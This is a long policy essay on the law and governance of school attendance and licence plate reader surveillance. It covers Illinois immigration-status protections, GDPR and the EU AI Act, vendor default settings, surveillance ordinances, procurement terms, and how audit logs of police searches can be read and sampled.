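| Title VI, intentional discrimination | Yes | The agency that provides the money |
| Title VI, impact alone | No, since 2001 | Agencies that still have impact rules |
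| Fourth Amendment | Yes, under Section 1983 | A criminal court can exclude the evidence |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes | The Justice Department |
| FERPA | No, since *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) | The Education Department, which can withhold money |
| HIPAA | No | The Department of Health and Human Services, which can impose fines |

Illinois has added a right that federal law lacks. Since July 1, 2026, anyone harmed by a violation of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0288* can sue a public school within two years, without first filing an administrative complaint. The Act bars schools from excluding children because of their own or their parents' immigration status, and from using practices that have that effect. Schools may not ask about status unless the law requires it, list birthplace or nationality as directory information, or threaten to disclose anyone's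 status. Courts can order a school to stop violating the Act and must award reasonable legal fees to families who win, but they can award damages only for wilful violations.

The Act's definition of "school" includes contractors, so a software vendor may also be liable. But the Act covers information related to citizenship or immigration status, and this does not clearly include a license-plate sighting or a home address, even though either may be more useful to an officer. The Act also has an exception for 8 U.S.C. 1373 and 1644, federal laws that stop states from forbidding officials to share immigration status with the federal government. A school that knows a family's status may therefore be able to tell ICE without breaching the Act's disclosure rules, though student-records laws still apply. For this reason, it is safest for schools not to learn a family's immigration status.

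A second Illinois law, *Public Act 104-0440*, lets people sue anyone who knowingly violates the state or federal constitution while carrying out civil immigration enforcement. It targets the agent rather than the school, and the agent can plead qualified immunity, which protects officials who did not violate clearly established law.

### One attendance system, five answers

Suppose that Leila's district is in Illinois and has 5,000 pupils, 400 of whom speak Somali at home. The menu of excuses doesn't include Eid, and in one term the software sends warning letters to 24% of the Somali-speaking pupils (96) and 8% of the others (368). Every Friday the district also emails the town police a list of absent pupils with their names, addresses and birthplaces.

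| Question | Likely answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Singled out on purpose? | No. The menu is old and nobody chose it to burden Somali families | An email in which an official refuses the Eid entry to push these families out |
| Unjustified burden? | Yes. An extra menu entry would catch truants just as well | Evidence that most of the 96 letters had nothing to do with festivals |
| Unlawful search? | No. A teacher marked a register | Police use of plate readers to trace the families' cars for a month |
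| Unlawful disclosure? | Yes. The police list fits no FERPA exception | A court order, or a real emergency involving a particular child |
| Can the family sue? | Yes, under state law | Moving the district to a state without such laws |

The family's strongest claims may not address the worst harm. It could challenge the letters under the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003. If 60 of the 96 letters were due to festivals, the new menu entry would reduce the Somali-speaking pupils' rate to 9%, which would be strong evidence that the district had a fair alternative. The Friday email is probably more dangerous, but FERPA gives the family no right to sue over it. Public Act 104-0288 might, because birthplace can suggest immigration status and the school has no direct knowledge of that status. If the district deleted the birthplace column and kept sending names and addresses, that claim would be much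 weaker, but the FERPA violation would continue.

### The same system in Europe, Britain and India

In the European Union, the Friday email would be the easiest part to challenge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data and restricts reusing data for a new purpose. A school could not send its whole absence list to the police unless national law provided for it, and families could complain to a regulator or sue for compensation. Data on religion, ethnicity and health get extra protection, as do biometric data used to identify someone. The Swedish school board that used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils had obtained consent, but the regulator rejected it because pupils depend on their school and cannot freely refuse. The EU's Race Equality Directive bans unjustified indirect discrimination in education, health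 care and social protection.

The EU's AI Act covers only some of these systems. It excludes software that follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a program that sends a letter after three absences. It bans emotion recognition in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and AI that predicts from profiling alone who will commit a crime. A European programme like Pasco County's would have to consider the second ban. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes exam monitoring, decisions about public benefits and some face identification. Checking a pupil's fingerprint against that pupil's own template is not on the list, but recognising a whole class from a photograph may well be. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and allow human oversight, and public bodies that use them must assess the effect on fundamental rights.

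The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties for uses such as education and benefits were due in August 2026 but now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The delay is partly due to the standards bodies missing their deadlines twice. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and complains that the delay only gives the EU more time. Until December 2027, the GDPR will be more useful to a European reviewer than the AI Act.

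Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, by religion as well as race, unless the institution can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The missing Eid entry would be hard to defend. The Act also requires public authorities to have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity before they act. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using face recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though the court had no clear evidence that it was. Maryland's inspector general cleared Omnilert partly because the system does not consider race, but a British authority that relied on that alone would be taking a legal risk. The duty governs how an authority decides, though, so a court will usually send the decision back without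 dictating the result.

India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme in September 2018 by four votes to one, but limited its use for children. Schools cannot require an Aadhaar number for admission, because education is a child's right, not a benefit that the state may make conditional. Parents must consent before a child enrols in Aadhaar, and no child may lose a welfare benefit for lack of a number if another document proves the child's identity. The Court also barred examination bodies from requiring Aadhaar unless a law authorises it.

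The judgment does not settle whether Uttar Pradesh may require Aadhaar-linked attendance in madrasas, because taking a daily register is not the same as admitting a pupil. A parent could still ask which law authorises the order for pupils, whether consent was real, and what a child can show when the scan fails. If the child can show nothing, the state would have trouble reconciling the order with the Court's reasoning. Karnataka's face-recognition system is instead subject to the broader test that followed from the Court's 2017 recognition of privacy as a fundamental right. That test requires a law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate means. Recording attendance is clearly a legitimate aim, but the state would find it harder to explain why a teacher's register could not achieve it.

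## Deciding who sets the rules

The law often lets an institution choose whether to share a record, so a reviewer needs to find out who makes that choice. At the Huffman Independent School District in Texas, the campus police chief's administrative assistant changed a setting to give US Border Patrol standing access to the district's license plate readers, according to records obtained by The 74. The assistant may have been following the chief's instructions, and the district has said only that it is "reviewing the matters". Dave Maass of EFF told The 74 that police agencies approve such requests indiscriminately.

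Whoever controls a system's default settings can override a policy without meaning to. Police in Mountain View, California, had a written rule that banned sharing licence plate data with other states and required the chief or a deputy to approve each agency's access. But the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that Flock switched on nationwide search for the city's first camera in 2024 without the department's knowledge, and several federal agencies used it. A statewide search setting was also on for 29 of the 30 cameras. According to the City of Berkeley, this let more than 250 California agencies run about 600,000 searches that Mountain View had not authorised.

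### Five decisions and who can make them

Every monitoring system depends on the five decisions below. If nobody makes one of these decisions deliberately, the person or company in the second column usually makes it by default.

| Decision | Who often makes it by default | Who else can make it | Best placed to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system records | The vendor, through the product's standard fields | A state legislature that requires or bans a field | The elected board, after hearing from the families affected |
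| The threshold for an alert or letter | The vendor, or staff who adjust the setting | A legislature, as with California's three-day truancy rule | The board, using test results |
| Who receives the record | Whoever holds the administrator's password | The national executive, by demanding data, or a court, by limiting the demand | The board to open access, senior staff to close it |
| How long the record lasts | The vendor, through its standard period | A board or a legislature | The legislature for the maximum, the board for anything shorter |
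| What happens when the system changes | The vendor, through an update | A board, if the contract requires notice | Whoever made the original decision |

### The vendor's menu

A vendor can change every customer's system at once, so it is best placed to prevent mistakes that no customer should be able to make. Flock Safety told its California customers that they can no longer share with out-of-state or federal agencies, "either deliberately or by mistake". It also blocks searches in California that contain certain words about immigration or reproductive health care. Removing a sharing link stops all searches through it, whereas an officer can get around the word filter by typing a different reason.

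Flock also writes the list of reasons officers can give for a search. Officers must pick at least one offence type, but a written explanation is optional unless their agency requires one, according to Flock Safety's *Offense Type Dropdown*. Camera owners who want to block some searches must therefore use the company's categories. In Little Elm, Texas, a detective chose "immigration" while helping the Department of Homeland Security with a sex-crimes case. A town that blocked immigration searches would have blocked that one too, even if it wanted to help with the case.

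The vendor's interests also affect its defaults. Marketing material that Flock gave the Alvin school district offered "access to available cameras in your community and beyond your jurisdiction". A company that sells a network has a reason to make joining easy. Langley calls the retention periods that existing customers keep "democratically approved". That description fits a city whose council voted on the retention period, but not a school district that never discussed the 30-day default that came with its cameras.

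Flock's default for federal agencies is better. Flock Safety's *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* explains that federal users cannot see a local agency until it chooses to be visible, and that each request then needs the agency's approval. This protects agencies that do nothing, but it does not determine which employee may approve a request.

### Staff and the elected board

Staff need some freedom to act between board meetings, which are often weeks apart. Mountain View's police chief shut down all 30 cameras on February 2, 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract on February 24. If the chief had waited for the council, the cameras would have run for three more weeks under a vendor the chief no longer trusted.

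Opening access carries a different risk from closing it, because an outside agency keeps whatever it has copied even if the school later closes access. A sensible rule would let any senior employee close access but only the board open it. In an emergency such as a kidnapping, the police chief could still run one search and pass on the result without giving the outside agency a login.

The main reason to let a school board set the rules is that parents can question it in public and vote its members out. Some districts, such as Liberty City, already have strict rules against disclosing pupils' records. But staff elsewhere may not know their district's rule, or may ignore it. *Trump's Massive Deportation Database Puts Students at Risk* (Keierleber, 2025) cites a survey in which 17% of teachers said their schools had given pupils' grades, attendance and discipline records to immigration authorities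 in the previous school year. The share of schools that did so may be lower, since several teachers could be describing the same disclosure or repeating a rumour. Even so, a board should not assume that its staff share nothing.

A board's policy should name the software setting it governs. An administrator can check "National Lookup stays off" against the screen, but has to guess what "We do not assist immigration enforcement" means for the software.

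### What a required council vote changes

Some American cities and counties require a vote of elected members before a department may buy or use surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California adopted the first such law in 2016. Quincy, Massachusetts, gave its councillors more oversight of surveillance technology in November 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026). Typically the department publishes a report on the technology's likely effects and a proposed policy for using it, and the council votes after the public has commented. A school district with its own board usually falls outside a city's law and would have to adopt a similar rule itself.

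Councils seldom reject surveillance proposals. By January 2022, seven California jurisdictions with surveillance ordinances had permanently rejected one proposal between them and had not ordered any department to stop using existing equipment, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet for Portland, Oregon, that argues for such laws. Supporters offer the low number as reassurance, and a critic could cite it as evidence that the laws are a rubber stamp, but it leaves out changes made before the vote. The fact sheet reports that most proposals were amended after comments from the public and outside experts. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* describes how police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew requests for plate readers and video-analysis software after councillors objected.

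When a law requires a vote on surveillance technology, what happens before the vote matters as much as the vote itself. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance let departments keep using older technology until the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved or rejected a policy for it. A department could therefore keep its technology by never submitting a policy. An audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), found 53 approved policies but also 31 older technologies without one, 22 of which belonged to the police. In 2024 the city's voters loosened the law, allowing the police to try new technology for a year without a policy and to keep using it after that until the supervisors decide.

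San Diego chose the stricter default, under which a department would need approval to keep using a technology after a deadline. But its staff counted more than 300 technologies needing review, and the council extended the deadline to September 2026, StateScoop reports. San Francisco's auditors suggest following San José, which sorts proposals by risk and sends only the riskiest to its council. San Francisco puts a device that counts park visitors anonymously through the same process as a drone that can recognise faces, and had one full-time employee to administer the law. With fewer proposals to read, councillors could manage a rule that a high-risk system must be switched off unless they approve it.

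Councils can also overrule the expert boards that advise them. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million Flock contract, and a council committee rejected it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). A month later the full council approved the camera network expansion 7–1, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

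San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board had more influence. In November 2025 it advised the council to stop using plate readers until the police had changed their rules, and said that both Flock and the police were breaking the city's ordinance (*PAB Review and Recommendation*, 2025). The council kept the cameras, which the police credited with more than 400 arrests, including those of six homicide suspects, and with contributing to a fall of more than 20% in vehicle theft, though crime was falling elsewhere too. But the police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, and the council promised to reconsider the funding after the ordinance's annual review, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). On November 16, 2026, the council dropped the cameras, according to McWhinney's *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (2026).

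It is hard to say how much of that reversal the ordinance caused. Opposition to Flock was growing across the country, and Rankin and Lauer cite a campaign group's count of more than 50 agencies that had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras by mid-August. Many of those agencies probably had no such law. The ordinance's clearest contribution was to set a date on which the council had to review the cameras. Such a review need not end in cancellation. San José's council voted unanimously in March 2026 to keep its cameras but scale back the programme, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

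### State laws that add a field

A state legislature can protect every district at once, including small ones without a lawyer, and a principal who can point to a statute can more easily refuse a sheriff. A legislature can also force schools to collect information they would rather not have. In 2025 Republican lawmakers in Tennessee, Oklahoma and Idaho tried to make schools collect evidence of pupils' immigration status. Bo Watson, the Tennessee sponsor, argues that undocumented pupils cost the state money and that nobody knows how many there are. Legislators do need to know what they are paying for, but Watson also wants to end the right to free schooling that *Plyler v. Doe* gives these pupils.

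Watson told Keierleber that if pupils could not produce documents, one would assume they were in the country illegally. This method would produce a poor count. In a state with a million pupils, if 1% of those lawfully present could not find their papers, schools would wrongly list about 10,000 children. A statistics office could instead estimate the cost from group totals, as the Dutch one did for student grants, and no school would need to hold a list of names. The bill stalled after a state analysis warned that it could cost Tennessee up to $1.1 billion in federal education money.

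Schools record some data that comes close to immigration status, often for the pupils' benefit. They identify recent immigrants and English learners to claim federal grants for teaching them, and a pupil who has lived in the country for less than a year can skip the English assessment. A school board that deleted this data would protect families from disclosure but could lose the grants.

State protections also need someone to enforce them. The Migration Policy Institute notes that Illinois requires a judicial warrant, subpoena or court order before it shares driver's licence information with ICE, but that states with such limits have often lacked ways to enforce them.

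### The 2025 order to merge government data

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate "information silos" between federal agencies. Agencies that cannot compare records may pay the same person twice or repeatedly ask citizens for the same facts. A national government is also the only body that can set one standard for all its agencies.

The order did not explicitly mention immigration, but the Migration Policy Institute describes it as a potent tool for the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Government Efficiency gained access to immigration-court files and to a health department portal on children who had entered the country without their parents. The portal includes therapy records, which seem unlikely to reveal waste or fraud. A narrower order could have specified which pairs of databases to compare, which fields to use and for what purpose,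 and kept all other data separate.

Experts told Keierleber that the order's broad wording could cover schools, state education agencies and their contractors. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that officials could compel local agencies to hand over the named records used to compile the totals that states send to Washington. As of May 2025, there was no evidence that immigration officers had specifically targeted schoolchildren's data. A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a privacy statute by executive order, so a district that receives a demand citing the order should still ask which law requires disclosure.

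### What courts and communities can add

Judges can make officials explain themselves under oath and impose limits on a president. The Medicaid injunction limited what ICE could receive, but only for the states that sued and only after ICE had obtained data. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor quoted by Rankin and Lauer, wants both democratic engagement with the rules and judicial checks on access. This division makes sense because a judge can decide whether police may trace a particular driver but is not well suited to choosing a data retention period for a whole town.

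The people under surveillance often notice problems that officials miss, such as an attendance menu with no option for their festival. Agencies frequently ask them for their views and then change little. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about a child-welfare risk score in the Pittsburgh area, police cameras in Detroit and Oakland's surveillance ordinance. It argues that agencies record what fits their forms, such as attendance counts and suggested improvements, and filter out demands not to use the system at all. Detroit fully documented its consultation but did not change its plans.

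Three cases chosen to illustrate a theory cannot show how often consultation fails, and San Diego's board did win concessions. But the diagnosis suggests a simple remedy. Consultation forms should include the option "do not buy this", and a council that rejects its advisers' recommendation should publish its reasons.

Communities also disagree among themselves. Many Black and Hispanic pupils feel unsafe at school, and some of their parents may want the cameras that others oppose. Giving a veto to whichever group spoke first would not settle this disagreement, and a majority vote could place the whole burden on a minority. Boards should consider each use of a camera separately and ask who gains from it and who might be harmed. Parents who want a camera to catch car thieves may well agree with other parents that Border Patrol should not search its data.

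### Terms to settle before buying

An institution has the most power over a vendor before it signs a contract. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 state contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 2.4% of the provisions, about 90, concerned fairness and accountability, so more than half of the contracts must have had none. In a separate national dataset, the average contract lasted seven years.

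Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Kim and Kesari say the system's contract had no meaningful provision for bias testing or independent audits. A testing clause might have exposed the errors sooner, although officials would still have had to act on the results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a proposal from a policy research group, recommends that states write model contract terms for school systems and that districts publish an impact assessment, with a short summary for parents, before buying any high-risk system. The table combines its main terms with Kim and Kesari's proposals and a stricter rule on notice.

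| Term | What the contract should require | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Error rates by group, from a tester with no stake in the sale, before launch and each renewal | Claims such as "tested for bias" with no figures |
| Notice of changes | Written notice before any new feature, default or recipient, which stays off until the customer agrees | A setting switched on unseen, as in Mountain View |
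| Data use | No resale or model training without parents' consent, and a full list of subcontractors | Misuse of pupils' data, which the proposal reports at a Los Angeles school contractor |
| Exit | A right to leave after a serious failure or civil-rights concern, with the data returned and deletion certified | Years of payments for a system nobody trusts |

A single school district has little power to set contract terms with a company that has about 7,000 customer networks. States can bargain together, and more than four in five of the contracts in the national dataset came through one cooperative purchasing programme. One good contract can protect many agencies, but weak wording can affect just as many. Extra tests cost money and may favour large vendors, so the Federation suggests workshops and template forms for smaller vendors.

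The proposal is less convincing in its recommendation that states prohibit or strictly limit software that labels objects as weapons. A contract and a written procedure can make cancellations binding, which would probably have prevented the Kenwood stop without a ban.

### When an approved system changes

A board approves a system as it is on one day. Langley says that Flock retrains its plate-reading models weekly as plate designs change, and nobody would want a board to vote on each update. The vendor can log routine changes, but the board should have to decide again when a change affects what the system records, who receives the records, how long they are kept or what they are for, or when errors rise noticeably. To detect a rise in errors, a district can keep 1,000 harmless test images and run them through every new version. If the old version flagged 20 and the new one flags 40, the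 update needs a new decision.

In Boston, a department that wants to use existing surveillance technology in a new way must go back to the city council, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. This rule works only if somebody tells the council about the change, so both the department and the vendor should have to report it.

An agency that receives surveillance data can also gain new powers while the system's settings stay the same. Suppose a school board agreed in November 2024 to share camera records with the county sheriff to catch car thieves. If the sheriff signed a 287(g) agreement the following March, some deputies could then arrest a pupil's father for deportation, even though the board's list of recipients had not changed. A sharing agreement should therefore end automatically when a recipient gains new powers, unless the board votes to renew it.

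Loose emergency exceptions can undo such a rule. Pandey and Saxena note that organisers in Oakland immediately saw that agencies could use the "exigent circumstances" clause in their ordinance to avoid it. San Francisco's narrower version requires an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the department must stop within seven days and report to the supervisors within 60.

To address changes that nobody notices, the Federation proposes that approval of high-risk school systems expire after three years unless the district can show accuracy, educational benefit and no unexplained gaps between groups. Kim and Kesari propose a similar rule, "no test, no renewal". The expiry date has to match the contract, because a district with a seven-year contract and a three-year approval might have to pay for four years of a system it could no longer use. The contract should let the district leave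 without penalty on the day the approval ends, and the system should switch off that day if the board has not voted on renewal.

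## Deciding who can audit, and how

Before a board votes again on a system, someone has to find out how people have used it since the last vote. For a shared system, the main evidence is the audit log. Licence plate readers have the best-documented logs, because reporters and campaigners have obtained millions of entries through public records requests. The lessons from these logs apply to any database that outsiders can search.

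### What an audit log holds and omits

Flock Safety gives its customers two logs. The organisation log lists searches by the customer's own staff, and the network log lists searches that covered the customer's cameras, whoever ran them. According to Have I Been Flocked's *South Carolina, January 2026* (2026), the organisation log for the police in Florence, South Carolina, had 1,188 entries in October and November 2025, and the network log had 952,902. A supervisor who read only the organisation log would have reviewed about one search in 800.

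An entry normally shows the time, the searching agency, the number of networks searched and a stated reason, sometimes with a case number. The searching agency's copy also shows the officer's account and the plate or vehicle description. Camera owners no longer see the plate or the officer's name. They get a code they can give the searching agency to learn more, according to The Ark, a newspaper in Tiburon, California.

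Even the full version leaves out hotlist alerts and what the officer did with a result. An account name also doesn't prove who ran a search. In Savannah, Georgia, an officer's husband, a federal immigration agent, used her account for nearly a thousand plate searches, according to DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026). The log would have attributed them to the Savannah police.

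A list of searches also can't show who changed a sharing setting. Police in Renton, Washington, told WAMC (2025) that they had never clicked a box to give federal agencies access, while Flock replied that it had never opted an agency into sharing. Contracts should require a dated record of every settings change and the account that made it, which would settle such a dispute. They should also specify what happens to the logs when the contract ends. *South Carolina County Demands Preservation Of Flock Audit Logs* (Wood, 2026) describes a county that had to ask for the logs to be preserved after its sheriff had already cancelled the contract.

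### Why the stated reasons are unreliable

The immigration labels in the Alvin school district's log do not reliably show why officers searched. Police forces told The 74 that some were a "clerical error", that the 238 marked "Test" in Grant County, Indiana, belonged to a confidential investigation, and that a detective had used the label for a sex-crimes case. None of the officials the newsroom contacted said they used the logs to check whether outsiders had legitimate reasons to search.

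Standard menus may make the labels more consistent without making them more accurate. California officers have had to pick a crime category since December 2025, and The Ark found that many agencies then stopped filling in the optional written reason. Dave Maass of EFF sees some value in the menu, because officers used to give only "investigation" as the reason for about a tenth of all searches. But he doubts that officers who know the public is reading will stay honest about controversial searches. Officers may therefore have been more candid in the 2024 and 2025 logs than they will be in later ones.

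Rankin and Lauer report that by January 1, 2027, Flock will require a code tying each search to a case in the agency's own records system, and will automatically flag emergency overrides for review. The code lets an auditor check a search against its case file, but it only helps if somebody does so. Wood (2026), in *South Carolina County Escalates Fight Over Flock Cameras*, reports that a former officer in Mauldin is accused of searching for an ex-partner's plate at least 166 times in five months, with a false justification each time.

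### Reading 733,000 searches

Alvin's log held 733,000 searches in one month. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take about 6,100 hours, or a month of full-time work for 38 people. Maass told The 74 that such reviews would be practically impossible, and he is right about complete reviews.

A random sample of 1,000 entries would take only a day, but the auditor would probably learn little from it about immigration searches, because there were just 620. The chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − 620 ÷ 733,000)^1,000, or 43%. The auditor would need about 3,500 entries for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

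Sorting the log by stated reason works much better. It brings up all 620 at once, and reading them takes about five hours. Sorting those by agency then shows that Grant County made 38% of them, so the auditor should phone there first.

Sorting only finds searches that officers labelled honestly. To find the others, the auditor needs a random sample and access to the case files, because a mislabelled immigration search looks the same on the screen as a search for a stolen car. If 1% of the remaining searches were for immigration, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

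Looking for odd patterns is the best way to find officers who search for private reasons. In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, lists warning signs that include searches with no case, searches for the officer's own plate, and searches for the plates of relatives or former partners, especially outside working hours. Repeated searches for the same plate are another sign. An audit in Colleton County, South Carolina, allegedly found more than 2,700 unauthorised searches involving 14 people in about a year, or nearly 200 a person, and ranking plates by number of searches would put such cases at the top. Camera owners can no longer do this for searches by outside agencies, because Flock has removed the plates from the owners' copy of the search log.

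An audit that relies on a short list of keywords can miss most potentially illegal searches. California bars agencies from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state bodies. Police in Tiburon checked their log of plate searches for July to December 2025 for terms such as "ICE", "DEA" and "federal", and The Ark, a newspaper, estimates that a search for those terms would have found about 500 entries. When the newspaper added the names of task forces that include federal agents, it counted 16,029 potentially illegal searches by 41 agencies.

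The Ark's definition is broad, and Tiburon's police chief objects that naming a federal agency in the reason for a search does not prove illegal sharing. But 18 of the 22 agencies that the town missed had used the town's own keywords, so the broad definition can't fully explain why the town missed them. Two sheriffs' offices made 96% of the searches The Ark counted. Reading a few dozen entries from each of the busiest agencies would probably have revealed most of the problem.

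Tiburon's policy is now to check at least five outside searches a month. At the rate The Ark found, about 1.3% of all searches, checking five a month for six months would have a 67% chance of finding nothing.

### Bluffton audits its own officers

The town of Bluffton, South Carolina, has installed roughly fifty plate readers since 2024 and takes oversight more seriously than most towns. In its proposal for the cameras, *Camera Upgrade and Expansion*, the Bluffton Police Department promised a case number for each search, quarterly audits listing every search and who ran it, and a presentation of the results to a citizens' committee. In September 2026 the department added software that automatically reviews searches and alerts supervisors to possible misuse, according to *S.C. Police Use AI to Detect Misuse of Flock Camera Searches* (2026).

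Bluffton's officers ran 4,966 searches in the twelve months to November 2025, so one person could read a quarter's entries in about ten hours. But none of these controls covers outside agencies. If Bluffton shares its cameras as widely as Florence does, its committee reviews roughly one in a thousand of the searches that reach its cameras. DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against the cameras, cites a rural North Carolina county whose log held 6.39 million searches by 4,129 agencies in five months.

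The committee is still worth having, because officers are most likely to abuse the system against people they know. The Washington Post found nearly 50 instances of officers charged with or accused of unauthorised use, many for tracking partners or relatives. If every agency audited its own officers as carefully, Bluffton would not need to audit outsiders, but it cannot tell which other agencies do.

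A town could therefore share data only with agencies that publish the results of their own audits, which is easier when the list is short. In February 2026, Belvedere, next to Tiburon, cut its outside sharing to six agencies in its own county, few enough for one police chief to call them all.

### What each auditor can see and compel

| Auditor | What it can see | What it can compel | Main weakness |
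|---|---|---|---|
| The system's owner | Its own staff's searches in full, outsiders' searches in part | Explanations from its own staff | It judges its own conduct |
| The vendor | Every customer's searches | Little, but it can lock accounts | It sells to the people it checks and has no case files |
| An inspector general | Files and staff of the bodies it oversees | Usually documents and interviews | It has no power over agencies elsewhere |
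| A state auditor or official | Many agencies at once | Records, under state law | Audits are infrequent and may rest on what agencies report |
| A court | Whatever the two sides must hand over | Sworn testimony and changes in practice | Someone has to sue first |
| Journalists | Logs released under public records laws | Only what those laws require | Delays, redactions and no case files |
| Academics | The same logs, compared across agencies | The same | Slow, and dependent on funding |
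| The people monitored | Their own movements and circumstances | Sometimes their own records | They seldom know that a search took place |

Inspectors general and courts can obtain evidence that a log omits. Maryland's inspector general for education reconstructed how a principal missed a cancelled gun alert, and the Medicaid lawsuit produced sworn accounts of files that ICE had failed to delete. However, they usually act after the harm has happened.

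As the vendor, Flock is the only auditor that can compare one officer's searches across the whole network as they happen. Savannah's police fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit tool alerted the department to misuse. In McDonough, Georgia, Flock flagged 32 searches, and the police department reviewed them and found no violation of department policy, according to WSB-TV's *Police tighten Flock camera policy, one chief says* (2026). Flock is making the tool mandatory by January and will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until someone has reviewed those searches.

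That reviewer works for the customer, which is a serious gap. In some towns the system's administrator is the police chief, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over their own searches. Langley hopes mayors and city managers will press for wider audits. Sending every alert to the city manager or city auditor as well as to the police would be more reliable.

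Audits also need to cover the vendor. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* counts more than 1,000 searches of the network in Dunwoody, Georgia, by accounts linked to Flock in 2025, with the operators' identities and case numbers redacted. Many of the searches may have been tests or product demonstrations, but the city's police could not tell from the log whether they were.

Journalists have found problems that internal reviews missed. In August 2026, a USA Today reporter working from public records asked police in Sarasota, Florida, about some 335 searches, which is how the department learned that one of its officers had allegedly misused the system, according to Sarasota Magazine (2026). Academics have compared many agencies at once. University of Washington researchers found that eight of the state's police agencies had shared their networks directly with Border Patrol in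 2025 and that ten others had let it in through technical "back doors", according to Axios' *Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* (2025).

The people monitored could often judge a search fastest. A woman who sees that a police chief she used to date has searched for her car 200 times can tell something is wrong without a case file. Van Pelt, in *Who Watches the Watchers?*, therefore defends publishing unredacted logs as the only check that works. The ACLU and EFF want such details kept private, since a published log would also let a stalker, or ICE, see which cars the police had looked for and when. For immigrant drivers, their concern outweighs van Pelt's. It would be safer to let the registered owner of a car ask whether anyone had searched for it, with a delay if a case was still open.

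### Audits that found federal access

Since 2023, Illinois has barred police from sharing licence plate data for immigration enforcement or for investigations of out-of-state abortions. Its secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, opened an audit of 12 local agencies in June 2025 after reports that Texas police had used cameras across the country to look for a woman who had had an abortion, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Capitol Fax (2025) reports that the audit found Flock was running a pilot programme with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and had no restrictions on data sharing, and that Giannoulias ordered the company to shut off CBP's access.

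Langley conceded that week that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate, after Flock Safety reviewed the same audit logs that its customers use. The company told Illinois Times that CBP might have used the data for human trafficking cases. This is plausible because the pilots had that purpose, and the logs might show which searches fit it. A week later, the auditors found that police in Forest Park had given CBP access through Motorola's system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group, so the problem involved more than one vendor.

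Virginia's State Crime Commission asked the state's police agencies whom they had given access. According to Carscoops, its January 2026 report shows that 20 agencies acknowledged giving out-of-state police continuous access and nine had given it to federal agencies, although state law allows neither. These are probably undercounts, since an agency can report only the access it knows about, and Mountain View's police did not know their own settings.

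A routine audit can easily miss this kind of problem. Minnesota requires one every two years, but the statute covers matters such as deletion, sharing and keeping a log of use, and a department can satisfy all of them while individual officers enter false reasons. The Minneapolis Office of City Auditor found that the city's police met every statutory requirement but also recommended independent review by a third party. In St. Paul the police commissioned the audit themselves, according to LOGIS's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Biennial Audit Results Report* (2025).

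Someone also needs to act on the findings. The California State Auditor (2020) reported that four agencies, including the Marin County sheriff's office, had not consistently met the state's privacy requirements. Tiburon, where The Ark found the 16,029 searches, is in Marin County.

San Francisco's police offer a better example. In June 2026 they announced that a review of about a year of outside searches of their license plate camera data had found some 300 on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. The police chief, Derrick Lew, said that none of these searches mentioned immigration and that no federal or out-of-state agency had direct access. The same searches had reached more than 500 other networks, and Lew said that San Francisco was the only agency to notice, California Insider's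 *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries From Federal, Out-of-State* reports. An agency that owns such data can check how outsiders search it, though very few seem to.

### Searches by ethnic slur or group name

Audit logs have also produced rare, direct written evidence about ethnicity. EFF found that more than 80 police agencies had run hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 with "roma", or an English slur for Romani people, in the reason field. Many entries mentioned no suspected crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered the slur six times when using a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. EFF found 400 more searches aimed at Traveller communities, especially Irish Travellers. The searches passed through thousands of other agencies' systems, and apparently none of those agencies objected.

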